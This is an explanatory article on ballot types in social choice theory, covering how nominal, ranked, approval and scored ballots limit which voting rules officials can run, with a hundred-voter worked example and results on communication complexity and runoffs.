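# Nominal, ordinal and cardinal ballots: how what voters can report limits the choice of electoral system

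## What a ballot records, and the three kinds of ballot

A ballot is the form on which a voter reports an opinion about the candidates in an election. On a nominal ballot the voter marks a candidate, on an ordinal ballot the voter ranks the candidates, and on a cardinal ballot the voter rates each candidate on a scale. The kind of ballot limits which counting methods can be used, because votes can be counted only from what voters report on their ballots. For example, if voters can't report a second choice, no counting method can take second choices into account.

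The subject belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' opinions into one decision. The theory goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, two eighteenth-century Frenchmen who disagreed about how to count rankings. *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002) defines a voting procedure by the ballots that a voter may cast and the way of counting them.

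### Profiles, rules and utilities

Theorists call the full list of ballots in an election a profile. With n voters, it has the form (b1, b2, ..., bn), where b1 is the first voter's ballot. A voting rule is a function that assigns each possible profile a winner, or several winners if there is a tie. Most rules of practical interest are anonymous, so the result depends only on how many voters cast each ballot, not on who cast it. For an anonymous rule, a table of these counts can replace the full list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains.

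Some authors use "profile" for what voters want rather than what they write on the ballot. *Categoric and Ordinal Voting*, by de Swart, van Deemen and colleagues, defines a profile as a list of complete rankings, one per voter, even when discussing elections in which each voter marks a single name. Brams and Fishburn distinguish a "voter preference profile" from a "ballot response profile". Separating the two is safer because a voter can want one thing and write another. A sincere ballot reports the voter's view as well as the form permits. A strategic vote is one the voter chooses for its effect on the result.

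Theorists often suppose that each voter has utilities, numbers for how good each outcome would be for that voter. Voters have these utilities even if the ballot has no room for them. When a ballot does have room for numbers, the 7 that a voter writes beside a name is a report, which may not match the voter's utility.

### The same voter on each ballot

Suppose a voter thinks A is excellent, B is fairly good and C is worthless. Here is how that voter might sincerely fill in each ballot. The approval ballot, on which a voter marks every acceptable candidate, has its own row because authors disagree about how to classify it.

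| Ballot | What the voter writes | What the counters learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (single mark) | A cross beside A | The voter picked A |
| Approval | Crosses beside A and B | A and B are acceptable, C is not |
| Ordinal | A 1, B 2, C 3 | A is better than B, and B better than C |
| Cardinal (0 to 10) | A 10, B 7, C 0 | The same order, with B much nearer to A than to C |

The ballot forms differ in how many distinct answers they allow. With three candidates, there are 3 ways to make a single mark, 8 sets of approvals, 6 strict rankings and 1,331 ways to write scores from 0 to 10. With ten candidates, there are 10 ways to make a single mark, 1,024 sets of approvals, about 3.6 million strict rankings and about 26 billion ways to write scores. The number of possible answers limits how much information a rule could use from each ballot, though a larger number does not make any one answer more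 honest or better considered.

A counter can turn the scores in the table into the ranking, and the ranking into the single mark, but cannot reverse either step. The ranking would have been the same if the voter had given B a 1, and the single mark would have been the same if the voter had preferred C to B. Neither a ranking nor a set of approvals determines the other. For example, a voter who ranks A, B, C might approve of A alone or of both A and B. Coarse scales can also lose information, because with five grades and six candidates, every voter has to give at least two candidates the same grade.

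### Rae's two classes and Blais's three

An older classification, from Douglas Rae's *The Political Consequences of Electoral Laws* (1967), has only two classes, categorical and ordinal. A categorical ballot requires the voter to choose one candidate or party. An ordinal ballot lets the voter express what Rae called a "more complex, equivocal preference". Ranked ballots were the obvious case, but according to Toplak's survey of the terminology, *Preferential Voting*, Rae's ordinal class also included ballots on which voters split their votes between parties or give several votes to one candidate.

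People who advise on elections still use Rae's terms and the wide sense of "ordinal". The ACE Project, an online reference work on running elections, classes the two-round system as ordinal because voters can divide their support between the rounds. Voters in that system don't rank the candidates; they mark one name and, if nobody wins outright, vote again in a second round. ACE also classes the block vote as ordinal, because each voter has several marks to distribute. Yet another ACE page defines an ordinal ballot narrowly, as one on which voters number the names in order of preference. Using the wide definition, ACE finds categorical ballots in over three-quarters of the systems that the democracy organisation International IDEA analysed in its handbook.

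The *Report on Electoral Systems* (2004) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, lists nine types of ordinal voting. They include ranking, striking unwanted names off a party list, giving one candidate several votes, and the limited vote, in which each voter has fewer votes than there are seats. All nine let voters qualify their choice in some way. This classification is a reasonable measure of a voter's freedom, but a poor guide to what counters learn from the ballot. For example, a voter who marks three names under the limited vote has not ranked those three against each other.

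In *The classification of electoral systems* (1988), André Blais saw no good reason for the habit of sorting systems first by their formula (plurality, majority or proportional). He started with the ballot, then considered the constituency, and finally the formula. He divided the structure of the ballot into three components: the object of the vote, the number of votes, and the type of vote. Toplak quotes his list of types as "nominal/ordinal/numerical". "Numerical" corresponds to what social choice theorists usually call cardinal.

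If the number of votes is a separate component, the limited vote can be described as a nominal ballot with several votes, and the two-round system as a nominal ballot that voters fill in twice. "Ordinal" can then keep its ordinary meaning and describe a ballot that puts candidates in order.

### The likeness to scales of measurement

"Nominal" and "ordinal" are also the names of two scales of measurement in psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, was responding to a British committee that had not agreed, after seven years, on whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. He proposed that there are several kinds of scale, which differ in how their numbers can be changed without losing information, and that each kind supports only certain statistics. The last column of the table below gives the ballot nearest to each scale.

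| Scale | What one can establish | Changes that lose nothing | Typical statistic | Nearest ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one renaming | Mode (most common value) | Single mark |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any change that keeps the order | Median (middle value) | Ranking |
| Interval | Equal differences | x' = ax + b, with a above 0 | Mean | Scores |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | x' = ax, with a above 0 | Coefficient of variation | None in common use |

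Nominal ballots closely resemble Stevens's nominal scale in some respects. When officials sort single-mark ballots into piles by name, the piles have no natural order, and the candidate with the tallest pile is the mode and the plurality winner. But the word "nominal" fits the whole set of ballots better than it fits one voter's ballot. The number on a footballer's shirt, Stevens's example of a nominal scale, does not indicate who plays better, whereas a cross separates one candidate from the rest. Brams and Fishburn interpret a vote for a and not for b as an expressed preference for a over b. However, a nominal ballot does not record any order among the marked candidates, or among the unmarked ones.

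A ballot scored from 0 to 10 is an interval scale only if the step from 4 to 5 means as much to the voter as the step from 9 to 10. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were really ordinal, and that means calculated from them were wrong to the extent that the steps were unequal. He did not want to ban the practice, since it often led to fruitful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions. The same problem is easier to see with verbal grades such as "good" and "poor", which have an order but no obvious distances between them. Adding up scores from different people also requires a reason to think that one voter's 7 means as much as another's, which Stevens's scheme does not supply.

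### Ballots that fit more than one class

Scholars disagree most about how to classify approval ballots. An approval ballot can look just like a single-mark ballot except for the instructions at the top, and Brams and Fishburn accordingly group approval voting with plurality as "nonranked" voting. Under plurality a voter may mark at most one name, and under approval voting any number short of all of them. Marking every name has the same effect as abstaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead classifies approval voting as a grading method, with "approve" and "don't approve" as the two grades.

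Classing an approval ballot as either ordinal or cardinal is defensible, and Stevens's test helps to explain why. A scale with two points has only one interval, so there are no two differences to compare, and any relabelling that keeps the order also has the form ax + b. The distinction between an ordinal and an interval scale therefore disappears. Even if we call an approval ballot cardinal, a voter cannot use it to show how far apart two candidates are. Unlike a plain ranking, though, it records where the voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates.

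Sources classify cumulative voting in even more ways. Each voter gets a fixed number of points, say ten, to divide freely among the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as grading with a fixed sum, the Venice Commission lists it as ordinal, and Electowiki, a wiki on voting methods, describes the cumulative ballot as a generalization of the single mark, since a voter can give every point to one candidate. The cardinal class seems to fit best, because the points are numbers that can express degrees. But a voter who would otherwise score A 10, B 7 and C 0 has only ten points to divide, and keeping the proportions would give roughly 6, 4 and 0. The points therefore record how a voter divides support, not how highly the voter rates each candidate. If only two candidates are standing, a voter who admires both and a voter who can't stand either may each write 5 and 5.

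Rankings can be strict or allow ties. With three candidates there are 6 strict orders, and Brams and Fishburn count 13 orders if ties are allowed. Of the 7 additional orders, 3 have one candidate above two equals, 3 have two equals above the third candidate, and 1 has all three level. A ranked ballot with ties can therefore record every division of the candidates that a voter could make with a single mark or with approvals. But a voter who ranks A and B level reports indifference between them, while a voter who approves of both leaves open which is better.

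Incomplete rankings are harder to interpret. Someone who writes 1 beside A and leaves the rest blank may think B and C equally bad, may know nothing about them, or may have tired of ranking a long list. The ballot looks the same in each case, so the counting rule needs a convention for blanks, such as treating them all as tied for last place. The form is still ordinal, but a ballot with only a first choice gives no more information than a single mark would.

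Some mathematicians instead read the single-mark ballot as a ranking cut off after first place. Toplak reports that they class first-past-the-post (plurality) with the ranking methods because it uses only the top row of a table of rankings. The same idea lets de Swart and colleagues find a plurality winner from the full rankings of 31 students choosing between Florence, Venice and Siena for a school trip. This reading is convenient for comparing rules on one set of data, but it describes the rule rather than the paper that voters fill in. Officials can count first places from rankings but cannot recover rankings from single marks. The reading also assumes that voters mark their favourite, which a strategic voter may not do.

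### Candidates or parties, one seat or several

The kind of ballot does not depend on what the voter is voting for. A Canadian voter marks one candidate and a Namibian voter marks one party's list, but both ballots are nominal, and the ACE Project gives both as examples of a categorical choice. The two ideas are also confused in the term "preferential voting". In Australia it usually means ranking the candidates. In European writing, Toplak finds, it usually means choosing a favoured candidate on a party's list, which a voter can do with a nominal mark and no ranking.

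The number of seats is also separate from the kind of ballot. The alternative vote, another name for instant-runoff voting, fills one seat, and the single transferable vote is its relative for districts with several. Voters rank the candidates under both, and the Venice Commission notes that the two differ only in how they distribute seats, which has no effect on how electors may vote. Single-mark ballots can also be used to fill several seats. Under the single non-transferable vote, each voter marks one name, and the candidates with the most marks win the seats.

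### The hundred-voter example

An invented election illustrates what each ballot leaves out. One hundred voters, in three groups, choose one winner from A, B and C, and everyone votes sincerely. The table gives three versions of the electorate. Scores run from 0 to 10, and we can also read them as utilities if we assume that a 10 means the same to every voter.

| Electorate | Voters | Single mark | Ranking | Scores |
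|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | A | A, B, C | A 10, B 7, C 0 |
| First | 35 | C | C, B, A | C 10, B 6, A 0 |
| First | 25 | B | B, C, A | B 10, C 3, A 2 |
| Second | 40 | A | A, B, C | A 10, B 1, C 0 |
| Second | 35 | C | C, B, A | C 10, B 1, A 0 |
| Second | 25 | B | B, C, A | B 10, C 9, A 0 |
| Third | 40 | A | A, B, C | Not specified |
| Third | 35 | C | C, B, A | Not specified |
| Third | 25 | B | B, A, C | Not specified |

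In the first electorate, A's supporters and C's supporters dislike each other's candidate but think fairly well of B. In the second, A's and C's supporters like B hardly more than their least favorite candidate, while B's supporters are almost as happy with C as with B. In the third, the second choice of B's supporters is A instead of C.

An official with only single-mark ballots would see 40 papers for A, 35 for C and 25 for B in all three electorates, and so could not tell them apart. Rankings would distinguish the third electorate from the other two, but only scores would distinguish the first from the second.

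## Which voting systems each kind of ballot makes possible

Officials can run a voting rule on a given kind of ballot only if the rule gives the same result for any two electorates whose ballots are identical. If a rule should elect A in one town and C in another, but the two towns hand in identical ballots, officials cannot tell which candidate to announce.

To state this exactly, let b(E) be the list of ballots that an electorate E would sincerely fill in, and let f be a rule that picks a winner from the voters' full opinions. Officials can run f on the ballots if and only if, for every pair of electorates E and E′,

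b(E) = b(E′) implies f(E) = f(E′).

The "if" part holds because officials could pick any electorate that would have cast the ballots they received and announce its winner. The condition guarantees that every such electorate has the same winner.

### Applying the test

The table below shows the winners in the hundred-voter example under four rules. With three candidates, the Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a third.

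| Rule | First electorate | Second electorate | Third electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A | A |
| Instant-runoff voting | C | C | A |
| Borda count | B | B | B |
| Highest total score | B | C | Scores not specified |

The single marks are the same in all three electorates. Under instant-runoff voting, B has the fewest first-choice votes and drops out. In the first electorate, B's supporters prefer C to A, so C wins by 60 votes to 40. In the third, they prefer A to C, so A wins by 65 to 35. Instant-runoff voting therefore fails the test for single-mark ballots.

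The first and second electorates have the same rankings but different total scores. In the first, B has 740 points, A has 450 and C has 425. In the second, C has 575, A has 400 and B has 325. The rankings alone therefore don't determine which candidate has the highest total.

A ballot can't support a system if two electorates could cast the same ballots but have different winners under that system. One such pair is enough to rule the system out, but finding the same winner in a few electorates doesn't show that the system will work. The Borda count elects B in all three electorates, but officials still can't run it on single marks. If A's 40 supporters in the first electorate ranked C second instead of B, the single marks would stay the same and the Borda winner would change from B to C.

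The test also assumes that voters vote only once. Under the two-round system, A and C would advance to a second round, where C would win in the first electorate and A in the third. The second round gives officials the information that a single round of marks lacks. Officials could reproduce instant-runoff voting with single marks alone by holding more rounds and removing the last-placed candidate each time, provided that voters' opinions did not change.

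Changing the ballot can change the winner even if the counting instructions stay the same. In *Preference Aggregation over Restricted Ballot Languages*, Endriss, Pini and colleagues devised one set of instructions for several kinds of ballot. A candidate's score on each ballot is the length of the longest chain of successively worse candidates below it. On a single-mark ballot, the marked candidate scores 1 and the rest score 0, which is plurality. On an approval ballot, every approved candidate scores 1, which is approval voting. On a ranking of m candidates, the scores run from m − 1 down to 0, which is the Borda count. In the first electorate, A wins with 40 points when voters mark a single candidate, and B wins with 125 when they rank the candidates.

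### The main systems

The next table sorts the main systems by the ballot that voters normally fill in.

| Ballot | System | Seats | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mark for a candidate | Plurality | One | Most marks |
| Single mark for a candidate | Single non-transferable vote | Several | Most marks |
| Single mark, in up to two rounds | Two-round system | One | A majority in the first round, or most marks in the second |
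| Single mark for a party | Closed-list proportional representation | Several | Each party's share of the marks |
| Marks for a party and for candidates on its list | Open-list proportional representation | Several | Party shares, then candidates' marks |
| One mark for a candidate and one for a party | Mixed-member systems | One per district, plus list seats | Most marks in the district, and party shares |
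| Fixed number of marks | Block vote, limited vote | Several | Most marks |
| Approval | Approval voting | One | Most approvals |
| Approval | Proportional approval voting | Several | How many approved candidates each voter would get |
| Ranking | Instant-runoff voting | One | First places among the remaining candidates |
| Ranking | Borda count | One | Points for position |
| Ranking | Bucklin voting | One | How few ranks a candidate needs to reach a majority |
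| Ranking | Condorcet methods, such as Copeland, minimax and ranked pairs | One | Head-to-head majorities |
| Ranking | Single transferable vote | Several | A quota of votes, with transfers |
| Scores | Score voting | One | Highest total |
| Scores | STAR voting | One | The two highest totals, then a majority between those two |
| Verbal grades | Majority judgment | One | Highest median grade |
| Points to divide | Cumulative voting | Several | Most points |

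STAR, short for "score then automatic runoff", is a hybrid. Voters score each candidate, usually from 0 to 5. The two candidates with the highest totals become finalists, and the one whom more voters scored higher wins. The runoff uses only the order of the two finalists on each ballot, but a ranked ballot is not enough because officials need the score totals to identify the finalists. In the hundred-voter example, STAR elects B in the first electorate and C in the second, although the two electorates' rankings are identical.

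Filling several seats can require more of the information on each ballot than filling one. In approval voting for a single seat, officials need only the number of approvals for each candidate. Proportional approval voting, which fills several seats, also depends on which approvals come from the same voter. Each voter gives a committee 1 point if it contains one candidate they approved, 1 + 1/2 points if it contains two, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 if it contains three, and so on. The committee with the most points wins.

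Suppose 60 voters approve of A and B, 40 approve of C and D, and there are two seats. Electing A and B gives 60 × 1.5 = 90 points, while electing one candidate from each pair gives 60 + 40 = 100, so the proportional rule elects one from each pair. Now suppose 40 voters approve of A, C and D, 20 approve of A and B, and 40 approve of B alone. Each candidate has as many approvals as before, but A and B now win with 110 points. An official therefore needs more than the approval totals to apply the rule.

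### Why the ballots do not form a ladder

Officials can turn scores into a ranking, with ties wherever the scores are equal, and a ranking into a single mark. They can therefore run plurality on ranked ballots. But if the ballots are ordered from single marks to approvals, rankings and then scores, a system that works on one kind does not always work on the later kinds, because officials cannot always derive an earlier kind of ballot from a later one.

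Approval ballots don't fit into the order from nominal to ordinal to cardinal. Suppose A's 40 supporters in the first electorate approve of both A and B, and everyone else approves only of their favorite. B then wins approval voting with 65 approvals. If A's supporters instead approve only of A, A wins with 40. The rankings are the same in both cases, so officials can't run approval voting on rankings. With four candidates, Endriss and colleagues find that 4 of the 15 approval ballots naming at least one candidate are consistent with a given ranking.

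Approval ballots don't show which candidate each voter likes most either. Suppose 40 voters approve of A and B, 35 approve of only C, and 25 approve of only B. Under plurality, A wins if the first 40 all prefer A, and B wins if they all prefer B. Officials therefore can't run plurality on approval ballots unless every voter approves of exactly one candidate.

This arrangement is what mathematicians call a partial order, in which some kinds of ballot are above others but some pairs, such as rankings and approvals, can't be compared. Even scores are not straightforwardly above approvals. A voter who scores A 10, B 7 and C 0 may or may not find B acceptable, so an official who counts every score of 5 or more as an approval is using a pass mark the voter didn't choose. Officials could avoid this problem by stating the pass mark on the ballot in advance, or by asking voters to rank the candidates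 and draw a line under the last acceptable one.

### Counting the possible ballots

With five candidates, the number of ways to fill in a ballot ranges from 5 to 161,051. The last column of the table gives each number in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A ballot that can be filled in N ways can carry at most log₂ N bits.

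| Ballot | Ways to fill it in, m candidates | Five candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mark | m | 5 | 2.3 |
| Approval | 2^m | 32 | 5.0 |
| Strict ranking | m! | 120 | 6.9 |
| Ranking with ties | No simple formula | 541 | 9.1 |
| Strict ranking with an approval line | (m + 1)! | 720 | 9.5 |
| Scores from 0 to 5 | 6^m | 7,776 | 12.9 |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 11^m | 161,051 | 17.3 |

These figures are upper limits. If most voters follow one of a few party recommendations, a ranked ballot will carry far less than 6.9 bits. The figures also don't determine whether officials could derive one kind of ballot from another, as rankings and approvals show.

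The order of the rows depends on the number of candidates, because the number of possible rankings grows faster than the number of possible scored ballots. With 28 or more candidates, there are more ways to rank them than to score them from 0 to 10.

### Fishburn's three classes

Voting rules that use the same ballot can draw on very different parts of the information in it. In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted the rules for ranked ballots by how much information about head-to-head contests they require. In the first electorate of the hundred-voter example, B beats A by 60 to 40, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

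Fishburn's class C1 contains the rules that need only the winner of each head-to-head contest, such as Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by wins minus losses. Class C2 contains the rules that also need the vote counts, such as minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. The Borda count also belongs to C2, because a candidate's Borda score is the sum of that candidate's votes in all the head-to-head contests (B's score of 125 is 60 + 65). Class C3 contains every rule that needs other information from the rankings.

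Plurality and instant-runoff voting are both in C3, as a small example shows. Six voters rank three candidates, in two possible electorates.

| Ranking | Electorate X | Electorate Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 voters | 1 voter |
| B, A, C | 1 voter | 3 voters |
| C, B, A | 2 voters | None |
| C, A, B | None | 2 voters |

In both electorates, A and B tie 3 to 3, and each beats C 4 to 2. But plurality and instant-runoff voting both elect A in electorate X and B in electorate Y. An official who had only the head-to-head results could not determine the winner under either rule.

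The example adapts a construction from *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024), which considers online platforms where each user sees only some of the options. The paper proves that the problem remains even if people rank larger sets. Knowing exactly how the population ranks every set that leaves out one candidate is not always enough to find the plurality winner, and in the worst case one can do no better than pick a candidate at random. The paper finds the same for instant-runoff voting. For the Borda count, comparisons of two candidates at a time are enough.

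Plurality is in C3, even though it uses only one name from each ballot, because it counts first places, which the head-to-head table doesn't record. Fishburn's classes measure how far a rule depends on information outside that table, not how much information it uses in total.

If voters can tie candidates or leave them unranked, the margin between two candidates no longer determines how many voters preferred each one. A 20-vote margin among 100 voters must mean 60 to 40 if everyone ranks every candidate, but it could also mean 30 to 10 if some voters leave both candidates blank. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) compares a version of minimax that uses margins with one that uses the number of votes on the winning side. On the ballots from the Govan ward in Glasgow's 2007 council election, one version selects Dornan and the other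 Flanagan. Such cases seem to be rare in politics, because the versions can disagree only if no candidate beats all the others. That happened in just 1 of 364 political elections in one of the paper's databases.

### How much voters must say

Another way to compare rules is to count how many ballots they distinguish. *Information and Representation in Computational Social Choice* (Frank 2011) describes a measure that Shin Sato introduced. Two rankings are equivalent under a rule if replacing one with the other on a voter's ballot never changes the result, whatever the other voters do. With five candidates, the 120 rankings fall into 5 groups under plurality, one for each first choice. Bucklin voting distinguishes 60 groups, and the Borda count and instant-runoff voting distinguish all 120 rankings.

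Sato used the measure to characterize plurality among rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, never penalize a candidate for moving up a ballot, and never elect someone whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Any such rule that distinguishes as few ballots as possible always includes the plurality winner among its winners. Frank notes a small error in Sato's work and proves the underlying theorem again, with one exception.

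In a particular election, officials need to ask for less than the number of groups suggests. In the first electorate, instant-runoff voting never uses the second choices of A's or C's supporters. If officials could question voters in stages, they could ask all 100 voters for a first choice and then only B's 25 supporters for a second, collecting 125 names. Complete rankings would require 200 names, two from each voter, because the last choice follows from the first two.

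Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) studied this kind of saving for eleven rules in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*. A rule's communication complexity is the number of bits that voters must send in the worst case, if officials use the sequence of questions that minimizes this number. The table shows it for n voters and m candidates, leaving out constant factors.

| Rule | Fishburn's class | Bits that voters must send |
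|---|---|---|
| Plurality | C3 | n log m |
| Instant-runoff voting | C3 | n (log m)² |
| Bucklin voting | C3 | nm |
| Borda count | C2 | nm log m |
| Ranked pairs | C2 | nm log m |
| Copeland | C1 | nm log m |

Naming one of m candidates takes log₂ m bits, which explains the figure for plurality. For Borda, ranked pairs and Copeland, no sequence of questions gets by with much less information than asking every voter for a complete ranking. Copeland's rule therefore requires as much information from voters as any rule, even though it uses the least detail from the head-to-head table.

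For instant-runoff voting, officials ask everyone for a first choice, eliminate the last-placed candidate, and ask only that candidate's supporters for their next choice. With n voters and j candidates remaining, the last-placed candidate has at most n/j supporters. If there are m candidates at the start, officials therefore ask at most n(1/m + 1/(m − 1) + ... + 1/3) follow-up questions. With ten candidates, each voter names a first choice and answers at most about 1.4 follow-up questions on average, whereas a complete ranking requires each voter to name nine candidates.

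Conitzer and Sandholm could not establish whether a better method existed for instant-runoff voting. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) proves that no method is better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a very large set of profiles that all have the same winner, but the ballots of any two can be mixed to produce a different winner. If voters gave the same answers for two of these profiles, they would also give those answers for the mixture, and officials would announce the wrong winner. Voters must therefore send enough bits to distinguish every profile in the set.

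The saving is greater if the candidates can be placed on a known line, such as left to right, and every voter prefers the nearer of any two candidates on the same side of their favorite. Each follow-up question then needs only a one-bit answer, left or right, and the total falls to the order of n log m. De Panafieu and colleagues think questioning in stages could suit small or low-stakes votes but is unrealistic for large political elections, because voters would have to stay online or reconnect when asked. On a paper ballot, voters have to give their whole ranking in advance, even if officials use little of it.

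### How much officials must store

Compilation complexity is the minimum number of bits needed to summarize ballots already cast so that the winner can still be found once the remaining votes are added. Xia and Conitzer, in *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, give the example of an election with several polling places, each of which could send a central office a summary instead of all its ballots. If no other votes were outstanding, the name of the winner would be enough.

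The information voters must report can be very different from what polling places must send to the central office. The Borda count requires complete rankings from voters, but each polling place needs to send only one total per candidate. For Copeland's rule, each place must send its head-to-head margins, because a candidate who loses a contest locally may win it overall.

Bucklin voting requires a different summary, a table of how many voters put each candidate in each position. Frank shows that officials can't convert either kind of table into the other. If one voter ranks A, B, C, D and another ranks D, C, B, A, every head-to-head contest is a tie. Every contest is also a tie if the two rankings are B, A, D, C and C, D, A, B, but A then has a second and a third place instead of a first and a last. Other sets of ballots have the same position counts but different head-to-head results. The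 summaries of ranked ballots therefore form a partial order, as the ballots do.

Instant-runoff voting requires comparatively little communication but a lot of storage. A polling place doesn't know which candidates will survive the early rounds, so it has to report how many first places each candidate would have in every possible set of remaining candidates. With five candidates, a complete table has 80 entries, and with ten it has 5,120. Under the Borda count, a polling place would send only one total per candidate.

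## The case for a single mark

Under plurality, a polling place has to report only one number per candidate, and anyone can check the overall result by adding these numbers. Voters only have to pick one name and don't need an opinion about the rest. In the hundred-voter example, A wins with 40 marks.

Ranked ballots make election night more complicated. According to the ACE Project, officials normally count only first preferences that night, and turn to later ones if nobody has a majority. Australian officials also count some later preferences on the night, whether or not they are needed, to give the public a reliable guess at the result. Single-mark ballots are also easy to recheck if every voter marks a paper listing all the candidates. Officials seal each candidate's pile in an envelope, and a judge can count it again. But where voters instead put one candidate's printed slip in an envelope,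 as in France, a judge can't later tell cast slips from unused ones.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that every citizen must be able to verify the central steps of an election without special technical knowledge. The case was about voting machines, and officials can count rankings by hand in public, so the decision doesn't rule out ranked ballots. But a count with several stages gives observers more to follow.

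A single-mark ballot is also hard to spoil. A voter can make a mistake by marking no name or several, while someone ranking ten candidates can also repeat or skip a number. How often voters make these mistakes has to be measured. An approval ballot is in principle even harder to spoil, because marking several names is valid, so this argument supports using crosses instead of numbers but does not support limiting voters to one cross.

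### Why plurality suits this ballot

An extra mark for a candidate adds one to that candidate's total, so it can never cost that candidate the election. Goodin and List (2006), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, made this clear line from vote to result part of a theorem. They started from Kenneth May's 1952 result about majority votes between two options, and extended its four conditions to any number of options:

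- The rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all candidates alike.
- It is positively responsive. If a candidate is winning or tied, and some voters move their marks to that candidate while nobody else changes, the candidate wins outright.

If each voter marks one name or abstains, plurality is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Suppose a rule made C a winner with 35 marks when A had 40. Because the rule treats voters alike, only the totals matter. If we swap A and C on every ballot, A has 35 marks and C has 40, and A must now be a winner because the rule treats candidates alike. But moving five marks from A to C in the original election gives the same totals, and positive responsiveness then makes C the only winner, which contradicts A's win.

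Goodin and List argue that officials who have only single marks to count should use plurality, but they don't claim that a single mark is the best ballot. They argue that the classic criticisms of plurality are really criticisms of the ballot. Borda, for example, complained that voters "cannot give a sufficiently complete account of their opinions". When Goodin and List apply similar conditions to approval ballots, they arrive at approval voting, so their theorem can't settle which ballot to use. Their practical argument for working with the existing ballot is that retraining a few hundred officials is easier than changing how millions of people vote.

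### Voting in rounds

Voters can report more with single marks if they vote more than once, as in the two-round system. In the first electorate, the second round elects C by 60 to 40, because B's 25 supporters have to choose between A and C.

*A taxonomy of runoff methods* (Grofman, 2008) classifies runoff systems by five features: the maximum number of rounds, how many candidates advance, the share of the vote that matters for advancing or winning, whether the rules change between rounds, and whether a winner needs support spread across regions. Indonesia's presidential rules, for instance, require a first-round winner to have over half of the national vote and at least 20% in half of the provinces.

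These details can change the winner. The table shows the results of several rules for the first electorate, assuming everyone votes sincerely in every round and nobody withdraws.

| Rule | After first-round votes of 40, 35 and 25 | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The election is over | A |
| Majority needed, top two advance (French presidential elections) | A and C advance | C |
| 40% is enough to win (Costa Rican presidential elections) | The election is over | A |
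| Double complement rule | A and C advance | C |
| Top two advance, plus anyone with over 12.5% of registered voters (French parliamentary elections) | All three advance, and most votes wins | A |

Shugart and Taagepera proposed the double complement rule, which calls for a second round if twice the leader's shortfall from 50% is more than the runner-up's. Here A is 10 points short and C is 15 points short, so there is a second round.

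B is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, but doesn't win under any of these rules. B has the fewest first choices, so B either drops out early or comes last.

Grofman shows that every runoff system with single marks has a close counterpart that uses rankings, because officials can work out each round's marks from the rankings. Instant-runoff voting is the counterpart of the repeated ballots that parties in the US House of Representatives use to choose their leaders, dropping the last-placed candidate each time. The contingent vote, which Queensland used from 1892 to 1942, is the counterpart of the two-round system. A system and its counterpart are certain to elect the same candidate only if voters are sincere and the same candidates stand. With separate rounds, voters see the earlier results before they vote again, and may learn more about the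 finalists. Supporters of an eliminated candidate also don't have to compare the finalists until they know who is left.

The reverse doesn't hold, because some ranked systems have no runoff equivalent. Under the Coombs rule, officials eliminate the candidate with the most last places. In the first electorate this is A, with 60, and B then beats C by 65 to 35. But single marks don't record last places. With first-round marks of 40, 35 and 25, any of the three candidates could be the Coombs winner, depending on the rest of the rankings. So whichever candidate officials eliminate after the first round might be the Coombs winner.

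Officials could overcome this limit by bringing candidates back for extra rounds. In the first electorate, A would receive 40 marks against B alone and 40 against C alone. The sum of these counts includes A's 40 first-choice supporters twice, so 40 + 40 − 40 = 40 voters prefer A to at least one rival, and the other 60 rank A last. The same method works for longer lists, but ten candidates would require 1,013 rounds, one for every set of two or more.

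### Single marks with many seats

The missing information matters less when there are many seats to fill. If the hundred voters were electing a 20-seat council from party lists named A, B and C, the parties would get 8, 5 and 7 seats, so everyone's first choice would be represented. Grofman notes that with S seats in one nationwide district, a party needs roughly 1/(S + 1) of the vote to be sure of a seat. That is half the vote for one seat, but under 5% for twenty.

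However, many countries add a legal threshold, and votes for parties below it elect nobody. In Turkey in 2002, with a threshold of 10%, 46% of votes were lost this way, and a party with 34% of the vote won almost two-thirds of the seats. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues, 2025) studies a remedy in which voters can name a second choice in case their first misses the threshold.

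In France's 2024 European election, 12.1% of votes went to lists below the 5% threshold. Delemazure and colleagues asked 1,000 people, recruited to resemble the French population, how they would have voted with a second choice. The share of voters without representation fell to between 9.2% and 10.8%, depending on the counting rule. When people could rank as many lists as they liked, it fell to between 7.2% and 8.7%. The gains are fairly modest, partly because many of the voters still unrepresented had ranked only one list. An official review in New Zealand found strong public support for a similar idea, but recommended a lower threshold instead, to avoid complicating the vote.

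### The order in which voters meet the candidates

A newer argument for relying on first choices alone concerns anchoring, the tendency to judge later options against earlier ones. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) model voters who each rank the candidates and divide them into acceptable and unacceptable. Each voter meets the candidates one at a time, approves any acceptable candidate who is better than everyone they have already approved, and never takes back an approval.

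Suppose two voters prefer a to b, three prefer b to a, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone meets their favourite first, each voter approves only that favourite, so b wins by 3 to 2. If everyone meets a first, the two who prefer a approve only a and the other three approve both, so a wins by 5 to 3.

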